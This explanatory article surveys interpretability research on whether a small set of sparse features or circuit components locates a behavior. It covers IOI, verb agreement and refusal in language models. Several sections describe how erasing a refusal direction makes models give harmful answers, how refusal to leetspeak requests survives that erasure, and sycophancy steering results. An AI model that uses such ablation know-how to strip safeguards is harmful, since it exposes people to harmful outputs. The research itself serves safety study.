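# Does a behavior that survives compression to a few features have a known location in the model?

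## What it means to reduce a behavior to a few features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers in this field often find that a small set of a model's internal parts can reproduce most of a behavior, meaning a measurable pattern in the model's output on a stated set of inputs, such as refusing harmful requests. They choose the behavior, search the model for a candidate set of parts, and test how much of the behavior those parts can reproduce. The set may contain only a few dozen parts, even in a model with billions of parameters.

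Reducing a behavior to a few features may or may not show where the behavior happens in the model, depending on what the features are and what the test did to the rest of the model. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give refusal as a cautionary case. Researchers have found a single direction inside a model that steers it toward or away from refusing, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

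### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They think of it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. At layer $\ell$ the stream is

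$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell .$$

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. A head moves information between positions in the text. For example, it can take information from the position of an early word and add it to the stream at the last word. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of values, passes each value through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each value in the longer list is a neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

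All the parts add into one sum, so a researcher can replace one head's contribution, run the later layers, and see how the output changes. Nearly every experiment in this field is a variation on this procedure.

### From neurons to features

Many neurons seem to have no single meaning, which makes them poor units for an explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns very little from knowing that this neuron is active.

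A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles overlap, so one active concept looks like faint activity in its neighbors. This interference stays low when concepts are rarely active, because few are active at the same time.

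Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, as Barez and colleagues point out, and a neuron can mix concepts without it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favors the neuron that mixes two concepts. They concluded that forcing a language model to keep few neurons active would not make each neuron represent a single concept, and they turned to decomposing the activations of trained models.

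Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on recorded activations of the first. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a long list of feature activations $a$, most of them zero:

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then rebuilds the vector from a fixed dictionary of directions $d_i$, one per feature:

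$$x = \text{decode}(a) + e, \qquad \text{decode}(a) = b + \sum_i a_i d_i .$$

The leftover $e$ is the reconstruction error. Training reduces both the size of $e$ and a penalty on total feature activity, which discourages using more features to shrink the error. Here, a feature is a direction $d_i$ in the model's activations, found by a trained dictionary, that is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning. Researchers find that meaning by looking at the texts on which $a_i$ is largest. For example, one feature is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

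That example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. The dictionaries held roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in $e$. The equation $x = \text{decode}(a) + e$ is exact for any dictionary because $e$ is defined as whatever the features missed, so it doesn't imply that $e$ is small or irrelevant to the behavior.

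A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing an activation from itself. Like an SAE, it uses a few active features; Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe it as a wider, sparsely active approximation of the original dense layer. A transcoder therefore stands in for a step of computation, while an SAE describes what is present at one point in the model. This difference can affect which features each method finds. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, so learned features can be compared with the true ones. In that model, transcoder features matched the true vectors about 53% better than SAE features did, by average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree).

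A circuit is a subset of a model's parts (heads, neurons or features) that researchers propose as the explanation of a behavior.

### The two names

The standard worked example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to ...", where the natural next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made it a test case in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they studied it in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

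The score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". At zero the two names are equally likely, and a positive score means that "Mary", the correct name, is more likely. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use that signal to turn later heads' attention away from "John". The last group, the name movers, copies the name that remains. A few heads work against the correct name, and they guessed that these might keep the model from being too confident. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to the same task, partly because its one-token answer makes success easy to score.

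### Removing parts and scoring the rest

Researchers test a circuit by switching off, or ablating, everything outside it. Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, list the three usual forms of ablation. Zero ablation sets a part's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another, randomly chosen input.

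Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation to zero ablation because zero is arbitrary and later layers may depend on a part's usual level. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain slot but removes which name occurred twice. The same circuit can score differently under another form of ablation, so a score means little if the reader doesn't know which form was used.

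Let $m$ be the behavior's score, here the logit difference averaged over many sentences. Write $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit, in which every part under study is ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define faithfulness as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

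For the IOI circuit, $m(M) = 3.56$ and $m(C) = 3.10$. If the empty circuit scores 0, a reasonable guess when the averaged activations carry no information about which name was repeated, then faithfulness is $3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87$. If the empty circuit scores 1.00, faithfulness is $2.10 / 2.56 = 0.82$. Wang and colleagues reported the raw gap, 0.46, and described the circuit as achieving 87% of the model's performance. They did not subtract the empty circuit's score, so their figure is comparable to a normalized one only when that score is near zero.

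A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. *Sparse Transformer* notes that values above 1 can occur when the ablated parts were, on balance, suppressing the behavior. The IOI heads that push against the correct name are an example.

Faithfulness alone is easy to satisfy. Wang and colleagues built a deliberately naive version of their circuit, leaving out the heads that push against the correct answer and the backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed. Its raw gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it did about as well on this measure as the fuller circuit.

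### Two measures of what is missing

Completeness is the degree to which a circuit includes everything that contributes to the behavior. Researchers use two published measures of completeness, which can disagree.

Wang and colleagues compare the circuit and the model while damaging both in the same way. For a subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score is

$$\left| m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K) \right| ,$$

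the difference between the circuit without $K$ and the full model without $K$. A complete circuit keeps this small for every possible $K$. Their illustration is a model with two separate routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one route has perfect faithfulness. Remove that route from both sides, and the circuit collapses while the model carries on with the other.

Wang and colleagues could not try every subset of 26 heads at every position, so they searched in three ways. Random subsets gave small scores, and so did removing whole classes of heads. A greedy search, which built up $K$ one part at a time to maximize the score, found subsets with scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference (the match with the 87% above is a coincidence). The circuit would have looked complete if they had used only the first two searches.

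Marks and colleagues ask a simpler question: how well does the model do with the circuit removed? Their measure is the faithfulness of the complement, everything outside the circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness}(M \setminus C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

One way to test whether a behavior depends on a few features is to ablate them and measure how much of the model's performance remains. The ideal is 0. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, ablating only a few features was enough to eliminate performance on subject-verb agreement (whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is"). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure and calls it "completeness", so a low completeness in its plots is good.

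Setting $K = C$ in the incompleteness score gives $|m(\varnothing) - m(M \setminus C)|$, the numerator of the complement's faithfulness. Marks and colleagues thus check one of the many subsets that Wang and colleagues' definition covers. This takes far less computation, but it can miss parts that the circuit omits. Suppose part A of a model prepares a signal, and either B1 or B2 can complete the computation. A circuit made of A and B1 has a faithfulness of 1. Its complement contains only B2, which can do nothing without A, so the complement's faithfulness is 0. Both values are ideal, even though the circuit omits B2. The incompleteness score reveals the omission at $K = \{\text{B1}\}$, because removing B1 breaks the circuit but not the full model.

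A bad score on the stricter measure, incompleteness, does not by itself show that a circuit needs anything added. Niels and Iván observe that when $K$ is empty, the incompleteness score is just the faithfulness gap, so a circuit that fails on faithfulness also fails on completeness. They also construct a case where a circuit with a superfluous, harmful part counts as incomplete, and removing that part fixes the problem.

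### Three experiments under one name

When researchers write that a set of features is sufficient for a behavior, they may have done any of three quite different things.

Wang and colleagues and Marks and colleagues kept only the set and ablated the rest. Barez and colleagues use the same operation for their sufficiency score, the ratio $m(C)/m(M)$. A high score shows that the kept parts can produce the behavior on these inputs while the ablated parts supply nothing specific to the input. Of the three experiments, this one gives the set the least help, but "the rest" often leaves out some parts of the model. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues ablated only the other attention heads and left the MLPs running as usual. The 26 heads they kept suffice only with those MLPs in place, since the model could no longer do the task at all when the researchers knocked out every MLP after the first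 layer.

A keep-only test also cannot reveal a second route among the ablated parts, because ablation disables active and idle routes alike. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its subject-verb agreement circuit in the model Pythia-1b, which consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. The circuit is nearly as necessary and sufficient as the full group of parts from which the search began, with about 1/6000 as many neurons. But a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about singular and plural, so the paper explicitly describes the circuit as one path by which that information travels from the subject to the verb, not the complete mechanism.

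A different experiment starts from a run in which the behavior is absent and adds the set's contribution. In the IOI setting, a neutral sentence might be "Mary and John went to the store; Peter gave a drink to ...", where neither name is the obvious answer and the logit difference should be near 0. If adding a few features from the original sentence raised it to 3.0, the recovery would be $3.0/3.56 = 0.84$. This would show that the set can trigger the behavior, but not that it can carry the behavior out, since the rest of the model is still running and may be doing most of the computation downstream. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make a behavior more or less likely, provide evidence of this kind.

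Jain, Yost and Abdullah (*Gotta Catch them all*, 2026) ran such a test on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They prompted Gemma-2-9B-it with 948 social situations under different personas. For each persona, they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, rather than an SAE to extract eight directions that summarized how the model's activations differed from a neutral run. Adding these directions to neutral runs recovered 98% of the behavioral shift for an approval-seeking persona and 86% for a warm, accommodating one, but only 40% for one that avoids conflict.

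They then removed the same directions from runs in which the persona was active, and the output barely changed, with an effect below 0.07 on a scale where 1 is the disruption from zeroing the whole layer. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.98, which is a share of a behavioral shift rather than of the effect of a very drastic intervention. The removal also touched only the last token at a single layer, and later attention heads could retrieve the same information from earlier positions. Even so, directions that were nearly enough to induce the behavior were not a bottleneck for it.

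In the remaining experiment, researchers take a run where the behavior is present and replace an activation $x$ with its reconstruction. They may use the whole dictionary's $\text{decode}(a)$, or only the terms that belong to the chosen features. Either way the error $e$ drops out. Barez and colleagues measure the outcome as loss recovery,

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstructed}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}} ,$$

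where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction loss. It has the same form as faithfulness. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 8.0 with the activation ablated and 3.5 with the reconstruction in place, recovery is $4.5/5.0 = 0.9$.

A good result here means that, at this one point in the model, the chosen features carry most of the information that later layers use. It is weak evidence about where the model computed that information. For example, at the last word of the IOI sentence, the stream already contains the answer after the name movers have finished. A single feature meaning roughly "say Mary next" might then preserve the logit difference almost perfectly. The behavior would have survived compression to one feature, but the result wouldn't show how the model chose between Mary and John.

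### Sufficient, necessary, located

In a given test, a set of a model's parts is sufficient if it reproduces the behavior and necessary if removing it makes the behavior disappear. Neither property implies the other. If a model has two parallel routes that can each produce the behavior, each route is sufficient and neither is necessary.

Showing that a component is necessary for a behavior doesn't explain the behavior either. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on IOI when they knocked out any one MLP, except the one in the first layer. That MLP is necessary for the task, but it may be necessary for many other tasks too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* leaves a first-layer MLP out of its search because ablating it wrecks the model's output generally. The later MLPs are necessary as a group, although no single one is.

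Location is a stronger claim than either. A behavior is located when researchers have identified every part of the model that can produce it on the inputs of interest. In the two-route model, that means finding both routes, including the one that stays idle until the other fails. The definition is this strict because someone who wants to remove a behavior, or confirm that it is gone, needs to know about the idle route. The active route can have a faithfulness score of 1 whether or not an idle route exists.

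Researchers disagree about how close a small sufficient set of features comes to that standard. Some hold that a behavior has in effect been found when a small set of readable features reproduces it and removing the set destroys it. Skeptics reply that these tests show one route the model can take, but not how many others there are. Arora and colleagues would look for circuits in the model's own neurons, which leave no reconstruction error and which, they argue, are sparse enough to use. The camp that Barez and colleagues call pragmatic judges an explanation by whether it helps with a safety task such as monitoring or steering, even if it covers only part of the behavior.

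## The case that a small sufficient set locates the behavior

Very few of the many possible subsets of a language model's parts can produce a given behavior alone. If researchers find a subset of a hundred parts that can, and the behavior disappears when they remove those parts, the simplest explanation is that they have found where the model computes the behavior. This explanation is even more plausible when the parts have readable meanings that fit together into a sensible procedure, or when someone who knows the set can predict how the model will behave on new inputs.

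Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) make this inference explicitly in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. They looked for the parts of four open models that write a refusal signal into the residual stream. In their view, a set of parts that reproduces the full effect of intervening on that signal "localizes where the direction is assembled", even if a smaller set would too.

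The strength of this argument depends on which of three sufficiency experiments supports it: keeping only the set, adding it to another run, or reconstructing an activation from it. Some of the best-known evidence comes instead from removal tests, which check whether the set is necessary.

### A hundred features for verb agreement

Marks and colleagues set the pattern for much of this work in 2024 with their study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They treated every SAE feature as a node in a graph, together with every SAE's reconstruction error, and scored each node by its indirect effect. Take the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Run the model on the first input, but give one node $a$ the value it has on the second. The indirect effect is the resulting change in the score:

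$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}) .$$

If $m$ rises from $-2$ to $-0.5$, the indirect effect is 1.5, and the node has a large influence on the choice of verb.

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every node, and each dictionary has 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. A cheaper estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the change in the node's value by the gradient of $m$, which is the rate at which the score responds to small changes in the node:

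$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a) = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) .$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once. The estimate assumes the model's response is linear, and Marks and colleagues found that it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They switched to integrated gradients, which uses gradients at ten points between the two values instead of at just one point. They then kept every node whose average effect, positive or negative, was larger in size than a threshold, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

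The sufficiency experiment kept only the circuit's nodes and replaced the others with their mean activations, using new sentences. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. Circuits built the same way from neurons needed about 1,500 of them to explain half of it. The gap was similar in the removal test, where it took hundreds of neurons to match the effect of ablating a few features.

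The comparison somewhat favors features. The circuits can include error nodes, each a whole leftover vector rather than a single direction, and removing the ones in the residual stream badly disrupts the model. Marks and colleagues also began the keep-only test at layer 2, because the earliest features respond to particular words and the new sentences contained different ones. The circuit they examined most closely, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like ...", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. They had raised the threshold to keep the nodes few enough to label by hand.

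That circuit describes a readable procedure. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. A second pathway starts with the same features but uses others that detect the end of the relative clause to carry the subject's number forward to the verb.

Another of their experiments gives a more practical reason to trust the labels. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, the classifier got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the gender of the professor or nurse 87.4% of the time. A person then read the descriptions of the features in the classifier's circuit and marked those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Ablating those features raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to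 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The person needed no examples that separated gender from profession. If the labels had been wrong, or if most of the gender information had reached the classifier some other way, the edit should have failed.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) repeated the verb agreement analysis with a different way of scoring nodes. Their method replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the parts of each layer. The choice of scoring method can greatly affect how accurate the scores are. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the IOI task, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for the new method.

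Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got nearly the same numbers as Marks and colleagues on verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 features recovered most of the performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to recover half. The result therefore holds under a different search method, but it wasn't tested with a different dictionary, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the original SAEs.

Pythia-70M is tiny, and the computation the search requires has been an obstacle in larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids interventions by fitting a sparse regression that predicts later features from earlier ones, and tests this method on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The method finds which features depend on which, but it doesn't measure how much each one affects the output, so its circuits still need an ablation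 test before they can support a claim about location.

### One direction for refusal

Refusal is the main safety example. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones at every layer and at several token positions, then selected the most effective difference vector. This vector is one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, an even more drastic compression than a few SAE features. It is not itself a feature in the SAE sense, since no dictionary was involved.

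"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reported that the direction was "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". To test sufficiency, the researchers added the direction while models processed harmless requests they would normally answer, and the models refused. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. To test necessity, they erased the direction throughout the model, and refusals of 100 harmful requests fell sharply.

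A single direction did this in each of 13 models from five families, but Arditi and colleagues chose each direction because it passed both tests on a validation set. Its success on new prompts shows that the effect generalizes, but leaves open whether other directions would also have passed. The necessity result also varied with context. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of one set of test requests without its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but to only 22.6% with it. Something other than the direction was still preventing most of the harmful answers when the model had that prompt.

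In Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, a combination of just two SAE features approximates a refusal direction and works at least as well as the original direction in a removal test. One of the two features seems to be most active on apologies. This evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and 100 prompts and the result depends on how many features are combined.

Later work suggests that refusal is less simple. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarizes two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

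In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, too vague to answer or beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean they were identical. When they erased the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

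The rest of Joad and colleagues' results give some support to the view that refusal has a location. Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal. Using SAEs, they also found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of specialized ones. Plausibly, the shared core determines whether the model refuses and the specialized features determine the style of the refusal. However, the researchers say that their interventions test whether the directions are relevant, not whether they cause the model's ordinary refusals.

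*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) raises a harder problem by testing requests in unusual scripts. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, removing a refusal direction computed from Arabic text eliminated 51% of refusals in English, so the direction carried over between languages. But across several small models, removing the English direction eliminated at most 2% of refusals to requests in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The models could read these requests and still refused them, by some means that the English direction did not capture. The necessity claim therefore holds for only some harmful requests.

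### Where the direction goes and where it comes from

A direction is a pattern in the residual stream, so finding one does not identify the heads and MLPs that produce it or respond to it. Two studies from 2026 tried to identify these components, one by working forward from the direction and the other by working backward.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) added or subtracted a refusal vector at one layer in each of three models and traced the effect forward to the output. They looked for a circuit made of edges, where an edge is the contribution that one part's output makes to a later part's input. In a keep-only test, they left the steering in place but reset every edge outside the chosen circuit to its value in the unsteered run. Faithfulness here is the share of the steering effect that survives this reset.

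To reach a faithfulness of 0.85, circuits needed 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B, or between 8% and 11% of the edges in each model. The edges outside these circuits had a faithfulness near 0. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

Vectors from three different training methods were not very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits shared about 90% or more of their edges, and a circuit found for one vector also worked for the others. This is some of the best evidence that a search can find something real about the model, because searches starting from three different vectors found largely the same pathway. However, all three vectors entered at the same layer, so they had the same downstream parts available.

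The circuits also gave some idea of how steering works. An attention head's scores determine which earlier positions it reads from, and its values determine what it copies from them. Freezing all the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%. Steering for refusal therefore works mostly by changing what the heads copy.

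Cheng and colleagues then compressed the vector itself. In Llama 3.2 3B, they set all but 9 of its 3,072 entries to zero, and the vector lost only about 5% of its effectiveness on one benchmark. They could also delete up to about 40% of the entries at random and keep most of the effect, which would be surprising if a few particular entries were essential. They concluded that the refusal signal is spread redundantly across many dimensions, although the first result alone would seem to pin it to nine entries. Many other selections of entries would probably be enough too.

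A more basic limit is that the researchers studied a change they had made themselves. The circuit contains only edges from the steering layer onward, because steering cannot affect anything earlier. If the model normally recognizes a harmful request in earlier layers, this method could not find that step. A steered model may also depend on pathways that matter much less when it refuses unaided. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) handles this problem by definition. It takes a "pragmatic view" that judges whether a feature mediates a behavior by the results of intervening on it, and leaves open whether features do this alone or through their interactions. That standard is reasonable for controlling a model, but too weak to establish where the model's own refusals come from.

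Siu and colleagues worked backward, which brings their method closer to the unaided model. Their components are coarse: each is the entire attention or MLP output of one layer. They first measured the effect of removing the refusal direction from the whole residual stream at a chosen layer. They then looked for a smaller set of earlier components that reproduces this effect when the direction is removed from their outputs alone. Their greedy search discarded the least useful component at each step, and they computed the final results on prompts the search had not used.

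| Model | Share of earlier components in the set | Effect of intervening on the set | Effect of intervening on all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The last two columns are percentages of the effect on the whole stream. Siu and colleagues call their sets sufficient because they reproduce an intervention that removes refusal. In the terms used for the other studies, the third column is a removal test, and it shows that the set as a group is necessary. The fourth column gives the evidence that the set can sustain refusal. Gemma and Phi kept refusing almost as before when the direction was removed from every component outside the set. This resembles a keep-only test, but a mild one, because the other components lose only one direction.

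The fourth column is much higher for the other two models. The two effects add up to 118% for Mistral and 126% for Qwen, which suggests that on some prompts intervening on either group was enough to end the refusal, so the set could not sustain refusal alone. Siu and colleagues say these models seem to spread the signal more widely, but they don't know whether the cause is size, architecture or training.

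Several checks suggest that the sets are more than an accident of the search. When the researchers broke ties at random, a core of 8 to 12 components appeared every time. In Phi-4-Mini, intervening on every earlier component lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 22.4 percentage points. Intervening only on the set, and on about half of the vector's dimensions, lowered it by 2. So the set was fairly specific to refusal, at least by comparison.

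However, the components in the sets supply only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. The rest comes from many small contributions that the search discarded. And Gemma's set, which has 13 of 27 components, narrows the location only to about half of the earlier network.

The two studies also differ on how few dimensions matter. Siu and colleagues needed about half of them to keep nearly all of the effect, far more than nine. They kept the largest entries of the vector, whereas Cheng and colleagues kept the entries with the strongest estimated influence on the output, and the interventions also differed. The size of a sufficient set depends partly on the search method.

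### One feature that withholds an answer

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a behavior related to refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. They wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and the model answered all of them correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

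The researchers considered several places where the answer might go wrong. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model usually hadn't lost the information about which option was correct. The error was already present in the attention heads that normally select the answer, which ruled out a late layer reversing a correct choice. These heads attended about equally to both options, and often slightly more to the wrong one.

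An attention score comes from comparing a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position. Goel and colleagues found a query-side feature, which they call "refuse-and-redirect", that is generally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else. It interacts with harm-detection features on the key side to lower the attention score, and this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for randomly chosen pairs of features. When they steered against this one feature, accuracy rose to 93%. Steering only the queries of some heads in the middle layers worked just as well.

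This result strongly supports the location view because the researchers ruled out other explanations, named a feature and a mechanism, and then restored most of the lost accuracy by intervening at the place the mechanism implied. But they tested only the effect of removing the feature. Testing sufficiency would require adding it to questions with no harmful statement and checking whether accuracy falls.

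If harm-detection features on the correct option push attention away from it, suppressing them should raise accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. Making the wrong option look more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread over many layers. They also found that parts of the reconstruction error interact with the refusal feature in ways they do not yet understand. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

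### Sets that pass tests in both directions

The best cases for location combine a sufficiency test with a necessity test on the model's unaided behavior. One of them is on the IOI task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary by hand instead of training one. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. The feature for "the correct name is Mary" is the average activation over all such sentences minus the average over every sentence. Each activation $a$ then has an approximation with only three active features:

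$$\hat{a} = \bar{a} + u_{\text{correct name}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}} ,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall average.

To test sufficiency, they ran the reconstruction experiment with $\hat{a}$ and scored it by the logit difference. To test necessity, they replaced $a$ with $\bar{a} + (a - \hat{a})$, which keeps the reconstruction error and deletes the three features. If the features carry everything relevant to the task, this should hurt performance as much as replacing the activation with its average. The dictionaries did well on both tests and also allowed precise edits. At least 80% of the time, replacing one attribute value's feature with another's changed the model's prediction in the same way as replacing the whole activation.

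The researchers took their activations from the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, and chose the three attributes because the earlier circuit analysis had shown that they mattered. The compression is very neat, but they did not use it to find the location. The result shows that the activations at a known location have a simple structure, which supports the earlier account without extending it to other parts of the model.

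Trained SAEs, which don't use such labels, did worse in 2024. With those trained on general web text, it often took 32 or more feature changes to clearly affect the prediction. In the later version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) found that some newer types of SAE came close to the handmade dictionaries, at least when trained on IOI sentences.

The other case changes the model instead of the dictionary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI with nearly all weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark.

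For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target performance with everything else fixed at its average. This is a fairly strict keep-only test, because the averages came from general training data and carried no information about the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits also passed the necessity test.

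The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. A researcher could inspect the other 32 by hand, which would be hopeless in a dense model, and so look for alternative routes directly without relying on ablation to reveal them.

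Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. Their model has to close a nested Python list with two brackets and a flat list with one. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is how the model works, a very long list should dilute the average and make a nested list look flat. The full model, with nothing ablated, made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. A faithfulness score cannot provide this evidence because it measures an ablated model's behavior on inputs like those used in the search.

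Even this evidence is limited, because the researchers interpreted only three circuits, which they picked because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. They consider averaging out the other parts an imperfect test, and think full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. As usual, the removal test can also miss an alternative route that shares some of the circuit's parts.

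A bigger obstacle to using sparse models for safety is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the frontier. Work on small sparse models has continued, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

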